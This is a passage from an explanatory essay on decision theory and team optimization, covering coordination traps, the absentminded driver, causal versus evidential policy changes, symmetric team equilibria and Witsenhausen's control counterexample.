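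From the south-west corner, the ground slopes down in both of these directions, from 1 to 0. It also slopes down at first along the diagonal, where p and q are equal and the height is 3p² − 2p + 1. The height falls to 2/3 when p is 1/3 and exceeds 1 only when p is greater than 2/3. The corner is therefore a local peak, and the selves can do better only by making a large change together.

In other games, a small joint change is enough to improve the payoff. Suppose two selves each choose a whole number from 0 to 10, and the payoff is the sum of the numbers minus three times the difference between them. If both choose 4, they get 8. A self that moves to 5 alone gets only 9 − 3 = 6, but if both move to 5 they get 10. There are eleven strict equilibria like this, with payoffs from 0 to 20, and the selves can move from each to the next by both adding 1. For one class of two-person team problems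 with whole-number choices, de Waal and van Schuppen give a procedure that starts from any person-by-person optimal strategy and determines in which direction to look for the best one.

Many computer methods search as the walker does, improving one component of a decision while the rest stay fixed. Mathematicians call this *coordinate descent* when it is used to minimize a function. Bertsekas's earlier paper *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the idea to decisions by several agents. With ten agents and two actions each, one round of improvement requires at most 2 × 10 = 20 evaluations, while comparing every combination requires 2^10 = 1,024. The difference grows quickly with the number of agents.

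This kind of search must eventually stop, because there are only finitely many policies and each change is an improvement, so the search never returns to a policy it has left. It stops at an equilibrium, where no single change helps. Bertsekas adds the rule that an agent keeps its current action if another is equally good, because otherwise the search might cycle among policies of equal value. In the game where only "all right" gives a reward, the same rule keeps a search that starts at "all left" from leaving it.

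Which equilibrium the search reaches can depend on the order in which it revises the actions. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a game that has costs of 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting each cost from 2 gives the Monday and Tuesday game. Suppose the search starts with right on Monday and left on Tuesday, which is worth 0. If it revises Monday's action first, it changes right to left and stops at the policy worth 1. If it revises Tuesday's action first, it changes left to right and stops at the policy worth 2. If it revises both at once, each day's action changes to match the other day's old one, which gives left on Monday and right on Tuesday. This policy is also worth 0, and the next revision changes both actions back.

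One could try to escape from a trap by revising several components together. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* considers choosing the groups by a rule of thumb, perhaps at random, but warns that success would depend on the problem and that there may be no meaningful guarantee. In the ten-self game, for example, a search that starts at "all left" and tries changing every group of up to nine selves will examine 1,022 other policies, all of them worse.

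## What changes when the agent cannot tell some situations apart?

In the games so far, no self acts more than once. An absentminded agent can reach the same information set several times in one play of the game, and each time is called a *visit*. "Changing the action in one situation" can then mean changing it on one visit or on every visit. Some bad policies cannot be improved by changing the action on any single visit, but can be improved by changing it on every visit.

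### The absentminded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home along a motorway. The second exit takes him home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he has to spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he must follow the same rule at both.

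If he can't randomize, he won't get home. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. But suppose he continues with probability p at each exit, using a fresh random draw each time. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up in the motel with probability p², so

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25.

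Randomizing makes the driver strictly better off, which couldn't happen in the umbrella example. Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. Isbell (1957) with showing that only absentmindedness makes this possible. If each self acts at most once, U is linear in that self's probabilities, so choosing some action for certain is at least as good as randomizing. The driver uses the same p twice, so his U contains p² and isn't linear. Tossing a single coin in the bar to settle both exits wouldn't help, because his expected payoff would be an average of 0 and 1.

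### Do planning and acting conflict?

Suppose the driver can't randomize and has decided to continue. When he comes to an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving the motorway then seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. But if his policy is to take exits, he must be at the first one, so he should continue.

He has learned nothing unexpected, because he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit. His tastes haven't changed either. His case therefore differs from both counterfactual mugging and Strotz's impatient planner.

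The conflict seems to remain when he can randomize. Under the best plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three. The weights 1 and 2/3 give a probability of 0.6 that he is at the first exit now. Suppose he reconsiders, and asks with what probability r he should continue from here on. The expected utility is

0.6 × (4r − 3r²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3r) = 1.6 + 1.2r − 1.8r².

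Keeping to r = 2/3 is worth 1.6, but switching to r = 1/3 is worth 1.8. The only policy the agent would not change on reconsidering it is to continue with probability 4/9, and its ex ante value is only 32/27, or about 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations differ between planning and acting, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. As *The Forgetful Passenger* restates their point, the best decision when planning is also the best when acting.

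Suppose the driver chooses only what to do at the exit in front of him and expects to follow the old plan at the other. Leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 from the first exit and 1 from the second, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two choices are worth the same, he has no reason to abandon the plan.

The calculation that favoured r = 1/3 treated the two exits differently. It applied the new rule to any later exit but kept the probability of 0.6, which holds only if the driver followed the old rule at any earlier one. Because he can't tell the exits apart, a driver who would change his rule at this exit would have changed it in the same way at an earlier one, so the fact that he can still influence the future doesn't justify treating them differently.

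Piccione and Rubinstein themselves describe the approach that holds the driver's choice at the other exit fixed, and they thank Aumann and Roger Myerson for help with it. They agree that it removes the inconsistency but don't think it settles the matter, because the driver might instead expect to repeat at the next exit whatever he does now. They find both assumptions intuitive but don't think either is always valid.

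### Changing one visit or every visit

Tewolde and colleagues distinguish two kinds of local change, named after causal and evidential decision theory. In a *causal change*, the self acts differently on one visit to an information set and follows the old policy on all other visits, because its choice now doesn't cause its choices on those visits. In an *evidential change*, the self acts differently on every visit to the information set, because its choice now is evidence that it chooses the same way each time. Neither kind changes the policy in other information sets.

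An evidential change, which is the "local change" of earlier sections, always produces another policy, but a causal change may not. For example, if the driver leaves at one exit and continues at the other, he does different things at points he can't tell apart, which he couldn't have planned in the bar.

To evaluate causal changes, let C(a) be the value of taking action a on one visit:

C(a) = the sum, over all decision points h in the information set, of P(h) × U(h, a)

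Here P(h) is the probability of reaching h under the current policy, and U(h, a) is the expected utility of taking a there and then following that policy. A policy passes the *causal test*, and is a *causal equilibrium*, if every action it might take in an information set has the highest C available there. A policy is an *evidential equilibrium* if no evidential change improves its ex ante expected utility.

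If the driver continues with probability p and exits with probability e = 1 − p, then

C(continue) = 1 × (4e + p) + p × 1 = 4e + 2p,

C(exit) = 1 × 0 + p × 4 = 4p.

At p = 2/3 both are 8/3. Dividing by the expected number of visits, 1 + 2/3, gives the 1.6 found above.

C(a) is also a partial derivative of U, which measures how fast U changes as the probability of a changes while the other probabilities stay fixed. In terms of both probabilities, U is 4pe + p². Its derivative is 4e + 2p with respect to p and 4p with respect to e, as above.

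This works because the probability of any course of events is a product, with one factor for each action in it. Taking the derivative removes one factor at a time and adds up the results. Removing the factor for one visit leaves the probability of reaching that visit multiplied by the probability of everything that follows it. The probability of reaching the motel is p × p, so its derivative has one term for each exit.

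Less formally, suppose the driver shifts a small probability ε from one action to the other at both exits. The chance that this changes what he does at one of them is proportional to ε, but the chance that it changes what he does at both is proportional to ε², which can be ignored when ε is small. A small evidential change is therefore worth the sum of the causal changes on the separate visits, and the causal test measures the slope of U at the current policy. The slope isn't enough to determine whether a policy further away is better.

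### Stuck at the first exit

If the payoffs are changed so that the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2, the best policy is to continue every time. A driver whose policy is always to exit only ever reaches the first exit. A causal change to continuing there would lower his payoff from 1 to 0, because he would still leave at the second exit. An evidential change would make him continue at both exits and raise his payoff to 2.

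With p again as the probability of continuing,

U(p) = (1 − p) + 2p².

C(exit) is always 1 and C(continue) is 4p, so three policies pass the causal test:

| Probability of continuing | Ex ante expected utility | C(exit) | C(continue) | Passes the evidential test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| **1/4** | 0.875 | 1 | 1 | No |
| **1** | 2 | 1 | 4 | Yes |

Continuing with probability 1/4 is the worst policy, but it still passes the causal test because U is flat at its lowest point. Coordination fails here as it does in the coin-tossing equilibrium of Monday and Tuesday, except that the failure is between two visits by the same self.

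The evidential test finds the best policy here because the driver has only one information set, so he can move from any policy to any other with a single evidential change. With two or more information sets, the traps described in the previous section reappear.

In another version by Tewolde and colleagues, the driver has three exits and gets 6 for leaving at the third and nothing otherwise. Always exiting is worth 0, but it passes the causal test because if he continued once, he would still leave at the second exit and get 0. If he continued with probability 2/3 each time, his expected utility would be 6 × (2/3)² × 1/3 = 8/9.

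The causal sums can also be wrong as forecasts of the payoff. For example, the driver with two exits gets 2 if he always continues. Leaving only at the first exit would lower his payoff by 1, and leaving only at the second would lower it by 2. Adding these losses gives a value of 2 − 3 = −1 for a switch to exiting, although the worst payoff in the game is 0. He can't suffer both losses, because if he leaves at the first exit he never reaches the second. The sum correctly shows that he shouldn't switch, but it overstates the loss.

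### Every best policy passes the causal test

The driver had no reason to change his best plan when he reconsidered one exit at a time. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves that the same is true for a large class of problems. In the title, a "UDT policy" is a best policy, and CDT is causal decision theory. SIA is the self-indication assumption, which here means that an agent should give each state it might be in a probability proportional to how often it expects to visit that state. The driver used this rule to get 0.6.

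In each state of a memoryless Cartesian environment, the agent makes an observation, takes an action, and moves to another state with a fixed probability, until it reaches a final state that has a utility. It remembers nothing, so its action can depend only on its current observation. Taylor assumes that the expected number of steps is finite.

Let N(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. The proof then has four steps:

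1. Suppose a policy fails the causal test. For some observation, it sometimes takes an action b even though another action a has a higher value, adding up N(s) × Q(s, ·) over the states where the agent makes that observation.
2. Change the policy so that, whenever the agent makes the observation, it takes a slightly more often and b slightly less often. Call the shift in probability ε.
3. The change in ex ante expected utility is approximately ε times the sum of N(s) × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)). By the first step, this is positive.
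4. The approximation leaves out only terms of order ε² and smaller, so the change is an improvement if ε is small enough. The original policy was therefore not a best policy.

Taylor doesn't divide the weights N(s) by their total. If the agent never makes a particular observation, the weights for that observation are all zero, so every action passes and the agent needs no beliefs about an impossible event.

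A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved the same result for finite decision trees by comparing the same derivatives. Taylor's version makes it easier to see that the result applies to predictors that run a copy of the agent.

Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem, Omega fills the closed box only if a simulated copy of the agent takes that box alone. The agent can't tell whether it is the copy, and the copy wants the real agent to have the money. The copy and the real agent each choose once. Taking only the closed box gains $1,000,000 when the copy does it and loses $1,000 when the real agent does it, so the causal test favours it by $999,000. Causal decision theory usually recommends taking both boxes because it considers only the real agent's choice.

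The converse of the theorem is false, as the driver who always takes the first exit shows. Taylor compares this to cooperative games, where a Nash equilibrium can be a poor one. She leaves open how to extend the analysis to cases where agent and environment are less clearly separated, such as an agent that simulates its predictor.

### How to count the visits

The causal test depends on weighting decision points by expected visits. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that gives each course of events its ordinary probability and divides this equally among the visits it contains. Under the best plan, the driver would then think he was at the first exit with probability 2/3 instead of 0.6. Leaving would seem to be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would abandon the plan and continue.

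The second rule can also make an agent lose money. Suppose the agent acts once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't tell these occasions apart. Each time, someone offers it a bet that wins $1.10 after heads and loses $1 after tails. If the agent thinks heads and tails are equally likely, the bet seems to be worth 5 cents, so the agent accepts. But it accepts twice after tails, so on average it loses 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1.10 = $0.45 per coin toss.

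An evidential reasoner doesn't have this problem, because it considers what happens if it accepts on every visit. But evidential reasoning goes wrong when combined with weights for the number of visits. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives an example with the same coin. Choosing Left pays 5 after heads, and choosing Right pays 2 on each visit after tails. At the start, Left is worth 2.5 and Right is worth 2. An evidential reasoner who uses visit weights gives tails a probability of 2/3, and so values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3. It chooses Right because it has counted the second visit twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff.

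If Left pays L instead of 5, the combinations compare as follows:

| Method | Value of Left | Value of Right | Chooses Left if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ex ante** | L/2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Causal, with visit weights** | L/3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| **Evidential, with ordinary probabilities** | L/2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Evidential, with visit weights** | L/3 | 8/3 | 8 |
| **Causal, with ordinary probabilities** | L/2 | 1 | 2 |

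The agent must account for the number of visits exactly once, either in the weights or in the supposed change. It then switches from Right to Left at the same point as in the ex ante calculation.

This agreement also depends on evidential reasoners considering changes in only one information set at a time. An agent's choice in one situation may be evidence about its choices in similar situations, and an evidential reasoner would then consider changes in several information sets at once. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* warns that the proof of agreement fails in that case, and cites a series of bets by Vincent Conitzer (2015) in which such a reasoner is sure to lose.

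### From best policies to causal equilibria

Every best policy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal equilibrium. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, credit this result to Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022). The first part holds because no local change improves a best policy, as shown earlier. For the second part, if a policy fails the causal test, some small shift in probability on every visit would improve it, as in Taylor's proof. That shift is an evidential change, so the policy is not an evidential equilibrium either.

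They show with one example that neither statement is true in reverse. The agent may visit one information set twice, where it chooses between L, C and R, and has another where it chooses between X and Y. With lower-case letters for the probabilities of these actions, its ex ante expected utility is

U = 5lrx + ry.

| Policy | Ex ante expected utility | Causal equilibrium? | Evidential equilibrium? | Best policy? |
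|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C, then X** | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| **R, then Y** | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **L or R with equal probability, then X** | 1.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that always chooses C can't get the 5 by changing its choice on one visit, because the 5 requires L on one visit and R on the other. An evidential change to an even mixture of L and R gets the 5 a quarter of the time. Replacing C with L alone or R alone wouldn't help, so someone checking for evidential equilibria has to consider randomized actions too.

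The policy "R, then Y" is suboptimal for a different reason. To reach 1.25, the agent must change its behaviour in both information sets. If it only switches from Y to X, it gets 0, and as long as it chooses Y, it does best by always choosing R. Evidential reasoning, in the sense used here, coordinates one self's choices across its visits but not the choices of different selves.

Without absentmindedness, each self acts at most once, so the two kinds of change are the same. Each equilibrium of the Monday and Tuesday game is therefore both a causal and an evidential equilibrium.

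The two concepts also differ when the agent has opponents. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to several players and shows that an equilibrium always exists. Tewolde and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a penalty shoot-out with an absentminded striker that has no evidential equilibrium for some payoffs.

### Teams that follow one rule

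Isbell thought of a forgetful player as an organization whose members act at different moments and have the same interests. If the organization has to give them all the same instructions, they face the same problem as the driver at his two exits. Emmons and colleagues study teams like this, in which players with interchangeable roles use the same strategy. They call such a combination of strategies *symmetric*.

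Their main theorem is that symmetric strategies are a Nash equilibrium if the team can't improve them by a small change that all the interchangeable players make together. No player can then improve the payoff alone, even by a large change. They acknowledge that the proof resembles Taylor's. If one player could gain by switching to an action, the interchangeable players could all take that action slightly more often. The chance that exactly one of them acts differently as a result is much greater than the chance that several do. Since it doesn't matter which one it is, the team gains, so the original strategies can't have been a local optimum.

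When the two taxis should make different trips, tossing a coin to choose a trip is the best symmetric strategy. If both are needed for the same trip, with a payoff of 1 for going together and 0 otherwise, tossing coins is still a Nash equilibrium but is the worst symmetric strategy. So a strategy that no single change can improve may not even be a local optimum, as with the driver who continues a quarter of the time.

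Emmons and colleagues give another example in which two robots need a resource that only one can use. Each robot is equally likely to value it at 4 or at 6, and knows only its own value. If both are cautious, one gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, that robot gets it, and if both are aggressive, they destroy it. The best symmetric strategy is to be aggressive with probability 1/6 when the value is 6, and cautious otherwise. Emmons and colleagues report an expected payoff of about 4.28 for this strategy, but the payoffs they state give 5.04. The robots can get 5.25 if one is always cautious and the other is aggressive only when its value is 6, but that requires giving them different instructions.

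A symmetric optimum can therefore be a Nash equilibrium while the team could still do better by treating its members differently. Sometimes even a tiny change is enough. If the taxis choose to go to work with probabilities p and q, their expected payoff when they should make different trips is

U(p, q) = 1.5 − 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

Raising p by 0.1 and lowering q by 0.1 increases the payoff from 1.5 to 1.52, but raising both by 0.1 reduces it to 1.48. Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from certain games with ties, small joint changes of this kind cannot improve a symmetric local optimum if and only if no player randomizes.

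To see how often the best symmetric strategies are random, they used GAMUT, a collection of programs that generate games. They generated 100 games for each of the 16 combinations of two to five players and two to five actions. They then searched for the best symmetric strategy in each game with SLSQP, a standard local search method, and with the replicator dynamic, a model of evolution in which actions that do better than average become more common. They ran each method ten times per game and treated the best of the 20 results as the optimum, since computing the true optimum is too hard in general.

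| | Random games | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff when all choose the same action** | −100 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| **Other payoffs** | −100 to 100 | −100 to 0 |
| **Games whose best symmetric strategy is random** | 36–60% | 0% |
| **Single runs that found the best result** | 30–93% | 24–59% |
| **Games in which at least one of ten runs found it** | 87–100% | 90–100% |

The ranges cover the different numbers of players and actions, and the last two rows also cover both methods. The program builds coordination games so that matching always gives at least as high a payoff as anything else, so these games have no unstable optima. The results for random games show that instability is common when payoffs have no structure, but they are weak evidence of how often real teams face it.

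Emmons and colleagues also measured how much instability could reduce payoffs. In the random games with unstable optima, they altered the players' payoffs by a tiny amount, in the most harmful way possible. All the players then switched simultaneously to their best responses to the others' old strategies. With the taxis, for example, a slight preference for the same trip would send both of them on it. The average payoff in the random games fell by between 56% and 90%, depending on the size of the game. This is a harsh test, because no player allows for the others reacting at the same time.

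The theorem implies that once a team of AI systems sharing one set of parameters has been trained to a symmetric local optimum, changing only one member can't raise the team's payoff. At least two members have to change to raise it, and the team may do worse than before if their changes aren't compatible.

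## When do local choices reach the best policy on their own?

The umbrella owner doesn't need to plan for all weathers in advance, because choosing sensibly in the rain and in the sun already gives the best policy. Local choices also reach the best policy for some agents because they remember what they have done, and for others because the shape of their payoffs rules out equilibria worse than the best policy.

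### Solving the week backwards

If the Monday and Tuesday agent remembers Monday's choice, it has three selves instead of two: one on Monday, and one on Tuesday for each choice it might remember. If it went right on Monday, going right again is worth 2 and going left is worth 0. If it went left, going left again is worth 1 and going right is worth 0. Each Tuesday self therefore does best by repeating Monday's choice. The Monday self can work this out, so it compares 2 with 1 and goes right.

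Game theorists call this method backward induction, and control theorists call it dynamic programming. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the most convenient approach when each decision maker knows everything that earlier ones knew.

The method relies on the environment reacting only to actions the agent actually takes, so that nothing done on Tuesday can change what happened on Monday. It also relies on memory. The probability of reaching a decision point is the product of the probabilities of the chance events and the agent's own actions along the way. With perfect recall, all the points in one information set share the same past actions, so the probabilities of those actions cancel when the agent works out how likely it is to be at each point. It can therefore find its best action without knowing how likely it was to get there. The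 forgetful Tuesday self has to estimate how likely it was to go right on Monday, and a low estimate keeps it going left.

Backward induction also takes much less computation than checking every policy. An agent that chooses between two actions on each of ten days, and remembers all its past actions, has 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 situations and 2^1023 policies. Backward induction finds a best policy with 1,023 comparisons, one in each situation. Tewolde and colleagues credit Koller and Megiddo (1992) with the general result that a computer can solve one-player games of perfect recall in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game.

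### Replies that the policy never uses

Memory doesn't remove every bad equilibrium. As shown earlier, an agent that remembers Monday can still settle on going left in all three situations. Of its eight policies without randomization, three are equilibria when judged ex ante:

| Monday | Tuesday after right | Tuesday after left | Ex ante expected utility | Best action in every situation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
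| **Right** | Right | Left | 2 | Yes |
| **Right** | Right | Right | 2 | No |
| **Left** | Left | Left | 1 | No |

In the last row, the bad reply to going right doesn't lower expected utility ex ante, since the agent never has to make it. But if the agent were in "Tuesday after right", switching to right would gain 2. We can rule out this equilibrium by requiring each self to choose the action that is best in its situation, even if the policy never leads there. A best policy need not meet this requirement. The one in the second row doesn't, but it already gets 2, so the mistake in its unused reply does no harm.

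This requirement makes each self update, which caused trouble in counterfactual mugging but is harmless here. In a situation that the policy sometimes reaches, updating drops outcomes that the self can't affect and divides the probabilities of the rest by the same number, so the ranking of actions stays the same. In a situation that the policy never reaches, all actions have the same ex ante expected utility, and updating breaks the tie.

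### The one-deviation principle

Suppose that in every situation, reached or not, no self can gain by changing only its own action. Then, by the *one-deviation principle*, no change to the policy can improve it, however many selves change their actions.

To see why, we take any rival policy and find a situation where it differs from the original but agrees with it in all later situations. From that situation on, the rival differs from the original in only one action, so switching that action back loses nothing. We repeat this for every such situation, then for the ones before them, until we reach the start. The rival has now become the original without losing value at any step, so it can't have been better.

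The proof needs four assumptions:

- **The agent has perfect recall.** Otherwise the value of switching an action back may depend on what the rival does earlier. The forgetful agent that goes left on both days passes the one-deviation test and still gets only 1.
- **Its tastes stay the same.** Strotz's impatient planner, for instance, would rank the same two plans differently on different days.
- **The environment reacts only to actions taken.** A predictor can violate this, as described below.
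- **The number of moves is finite.** Suppose an agent gets 1 if it presses a button every day for ever, and 0 if it ever misses a day. "Never press" passes the test in every situation, because one extra press earns nothing, but it is worth 0 and "always press" is worth 1.

We can relax the last assumption if events in the distant future have little enough effect on utility. The principle fails in the button example because utility there depends entirely on an infinite number of presses.

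### Payoffs that add up

An agent without memory is also safe if its payoff is a sum with one term for each situation:

U(a1, ..., an) = f1(a1) + ... + fn(an)

Every equilibrium is a best policy when the shared utility is a sum of terms fi that each depend only on the action in situation i, as in the umbrella case. Changing one action then changes only one term, so if no such change helps, every term is already as large as it can be, and so is the sum.

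The forgetful Monday and Tuesday game has the payoff U = 1 − p − q + 3pq, where p and q are the probabilities of going right on each day. Without the last term, the payoff would be a sum and both selves should simply go left. The product 3pq makes the value of going right on one day depend on the other day. We can see how large such a term has to be to cause a trap by replacing the 3 with a number c:

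| c | Value of both left | Value of both right | Which of these are equilibria? | Gap at the worse equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | −1 | Both left | None |
| **0.5** | 1 | −0.5 | Both left | None |
| **1.5** | 1 | 0.5 | Both | 0.5 |
| **3** | 1 | 2 | Both | 1 |

The Monday self gains cq − 1 by going right instead of left. If c is below 1, this is negative whatever the Tuesday self does, so local choices reach the best policy. If c is above 1, the Monday self's best action depends on what it expects the Tuesday self to do, and self-confirming expectations can keep both selves at a worse policy. Such a trap therefore requires a term that multiplies several selves' choices, but a small term may not create one.

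The payoff contains products of choices when several selves act in the same course of events. The umbrella owner acts only once on any morning, so no term in the payoff multiplies two of their choices. An agent that remembers Monday does have such products in its payoff, but backward induction still finds the best policy.

### Teams with a single peak

Many choices are a matter of degree, such as how much to buy or how hard to brake. Suppose an agent buys firewood on Monday and again on Tuesday, when it has forgotten how much it bought. It wants 12 kilograms altogether and dislikes carrying heavy loads. If it buys x kilograms on Monday and y on Tuesday, let its utility be

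U(x, y) = −(x + y − 12)² − x² − y².

This contains the product −2xy but has no trap. Each self does best by buying half of what the other leaves missing. Starting from nothing, the Monday self would choose 6 and the Tuesday self would respond with 3. The Monday self would then revise to 4.5, and the Tuesday self to 3.75. Both amounts approach 4. Buying 4 on each day is the only equilibrium and also the best policy, with a utility of −48.

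The payoff here is *concave*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. If a concave payoff is also smooth, its graph lies on or below the flat surface that touches it at any point. At an equilibrium, that surface doesn't rise in either self's direction, so it doesn't rise in any combination of the two directions either. No other policy can therefore have a higher payoff.

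Roy Radner extended this argument in 1962 to teams whose members observe different things. His theorem concerns *static* teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, restate it for costs instead of payoffs, so a convex cost corresponds to a concave payoff. In their version, a policy is best for the whole team if it is *stationary*, meaning that the expected cost has zero slope in each member's action given what that member has observed. This result requires that the cost be convex and differentiable in the members' actions for almost every state of the world, that the lowest expected cost not be minus infinity, and that the expected cost satisfy a condition called local finiteness at that policy. Sanjari and Yüksel add that local finiteness is too restrictive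 for some applications, and that Krainak and coauthors later relaxed it.

Local choices can miss the best policy when the payoff is concave but not smooth. In an earlier example, two selves chose numbers from 0 to 10 and received the sum minus three times the difference. If they may choose fractions too, that payoff is concave, but it has a sharp ridge where the numbers are equal. Two selves who both choose 4 are still stuck, because either one lowers the payoff by changing its number alone. If the penalty is instead three times the *square* of the difference, the payoff is smooth. Each self then gains by going slightly above the other, until both reach 10.

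The theorem also adds little when an agent chooses among a few separate actions and can randomize. Without absentmindedness, U is linear in each self's probabilities, and a product of two selves' probabilities, such as pq, is shaped like a saddle, curving upwards in one diagonal direction and downwards in the other. So U can be concave only if it has no such products, in which case it is already a sum of terms that each depend on one self's probabilities.

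Having infinitely many selves causes another problem. Sanjari and Yüksel consider infinite teams that want to minimize the average cost per member, where a change by finitely many members may not affect the average. Suppose each member's cost is the square of the number it picks. If everyone picks 10, the average cost is 100, and no member can lower it by changing only its own number. Everyone picking 10 therefore passes the one-at-a-time test, although the average cost would be 0 if everyone picked 0.

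### Witsenhausen's two controllers

Radner's restriction to static teams is important too. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, described a problem with two decisions and a simple quadratic cost in which the first decision affects what the second decision maker sees. A quantity x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x exactly and moves it to f(x). The second sees only a blurred reading y, which is f(x) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and has to guess where the first controller put it. If g(y) is the guess, the expected cost is

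J(f, g) = E[k²(x − f(x))² + (f(x) − g(y))²].

The number k determines how heavily moving x is penalized. Başar points out in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* that one can view the two controllers as a single agent that acts twice and forgets what it saw the first time. If the agent remembered, it could leave x alone and then name it exactly, for a total penalty of 0.

For k² = 0.01 and σ² = 80, the best linear rules move x almost all the way to 0, so that the second controller has little left to guess. Başar gives their loss as 0.792. A nonlinear rule reduces the loss to 0.331. The first controller moves positive values of x close to 5 and negative values close to −5, so the second can nearly always tell the sign of x despite the noise.

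Witsenhausen proved that the linear pair is optimal among all pairs in which at least one rule is affine, meaning linear apart from an added constant. Neither controller can therefore improve the pair alone, because the other's rule is still linear. This makes the linear pair an equilibrium, and in this example it is a trap with a gap of at least 0.46. If either controller switched to its part of the nonlinear scheme while the other kept its linear rule, the cost would rise to more than 20.

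The cost is convex in the two controllers' *actions*, but Radner's argument needs it to be convex in their *policies*. In a static team, a cost that is convex in actions is also convex in policies, because no member can change what another observes, so a policy halfway between two others always produces actions halfway between theirs. Here, changing the first controller's policy also changes the readings that the second controller responds to. The second controller can guess well if the quantity is always near 0, and also if it is always near 5 or −5, but it does worse if the two possible values are close together without being equal. Moving gradually from one good pair of policies to another may therefore pass through worse ones.

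Witsenhausen keeps kσ equal to 1 and lets k shrink towards 0. The cost of the best linear rule then approaches 1, while the cost of a simple two-value scheme approaches about 0.404. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, report Mitter and Sahai's result that nonlinear rules can beat the best linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

In the same preprint, Lu and Li claim to have found exactly when the linear pair is best. If σ is at most 1/2, it is best for every positive k. For larger σ, it is best only if k is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 their formula gives a threshold of about 1.98, far above the k of 0.2 in the standard example. They also ran a numerical search at 192 combinations of k and σ. In 39 of these, all below the threshold, it found a pair that beat the best linear one. The search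 supports the claim but doesn't prove it, because it could have missed better pairs.

Başar traces part of the difficulty to the cost function, which contains a product of the two controllers' decisions when expanded. Bansal and Basar (1987), in *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, studied a family of related problems and showed that linear rules are optimal when the cost has no such product, but the controllers may not find those rules. In one version, the first controller sends a signal u at a cost of k²u², and the second guesses x from a noisy reading of u. With the same numbers as before, the best linear rules give a cost of about 1.78. If the first controller always sends 0 and the second always guesses 0, the cost is 80, and neither can improve it alone, because there's no point in sending a signal that will be ignored or reading one that contains no information.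 Even without a product of decisions in the cost, the signal affects how useful the second controller's rule is.

A weaker form of memory can make linear rules optimal again in problems like Witsenhausen's. In a *partially nested* team, anyone whose information depends on another member's action also knows what that member knew. The first controller then has no reason to signal through its action. Lu and Li credit Ho and Chu with proving that linear rules are optimal in such teams if the costs are quadratic and the uncertainty is normally distributed (Gaussian).

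### When the environment predicts the policy

An agent with perfect memory can still go wrong if something predicts its policy. Suppose a lender rejects applicants it predicts wouldn't repay, and a loan is worth 100 to an applicant, who would lose 60 by repaying it. Backward induction starts on the day of repayment, when keeping the money is worth 100 and repaying leaves him with 40. He therefore plans not to repay, so the lender rejects him and he gets 0, whereas a policy of repaying would have gotten him 40.

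The requirement that removed the bad Tuesday reply leads the applicant to choose badly. On the day of repayment, he treats the loan decision as fixed, but whether he gets the loan depends on what he would do that day. Ex ante, he could gain 40 by changing his action in a situation that his current policy never reaches. In an ordinary game tree, such a change would not affect his payoff.

Using ex ante utility solves the applicant's problem, but it isn't always enough. Suppose an agent sees how a fair coin lands, then goes left or right. A predictor knows what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. It pays 2 if the agent goes right in both cases, 1 if it goes left in both, and 0 if the two differ. The agent forgets nothing and acts only once whichever way the coin lands, so without the predictor its payoff would be the sum of a heads term and a tails term. With the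 predictor, its payoff is the same as the forgetful Monday and Tuesday agent's, with heads and tails in place of the two days, so going left in both cases is again a strict trap. Backward induction can't start, because neither self acts before the other and each needs to know what the other would do.

However, the payoff can be concave even when there is a predictor, as in the Surprise Game described below. If U is smooth and concave in the selves' choices, and the selves all use U to evaluate those choices, then no equilibrium is worse than the best policy, whatever in the environment gave U that shape.

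## How does choosing a policy at the start remove the gap?

When the payoffs can trap the selves, the agent can still reach the best policy by choosing all its actions together:

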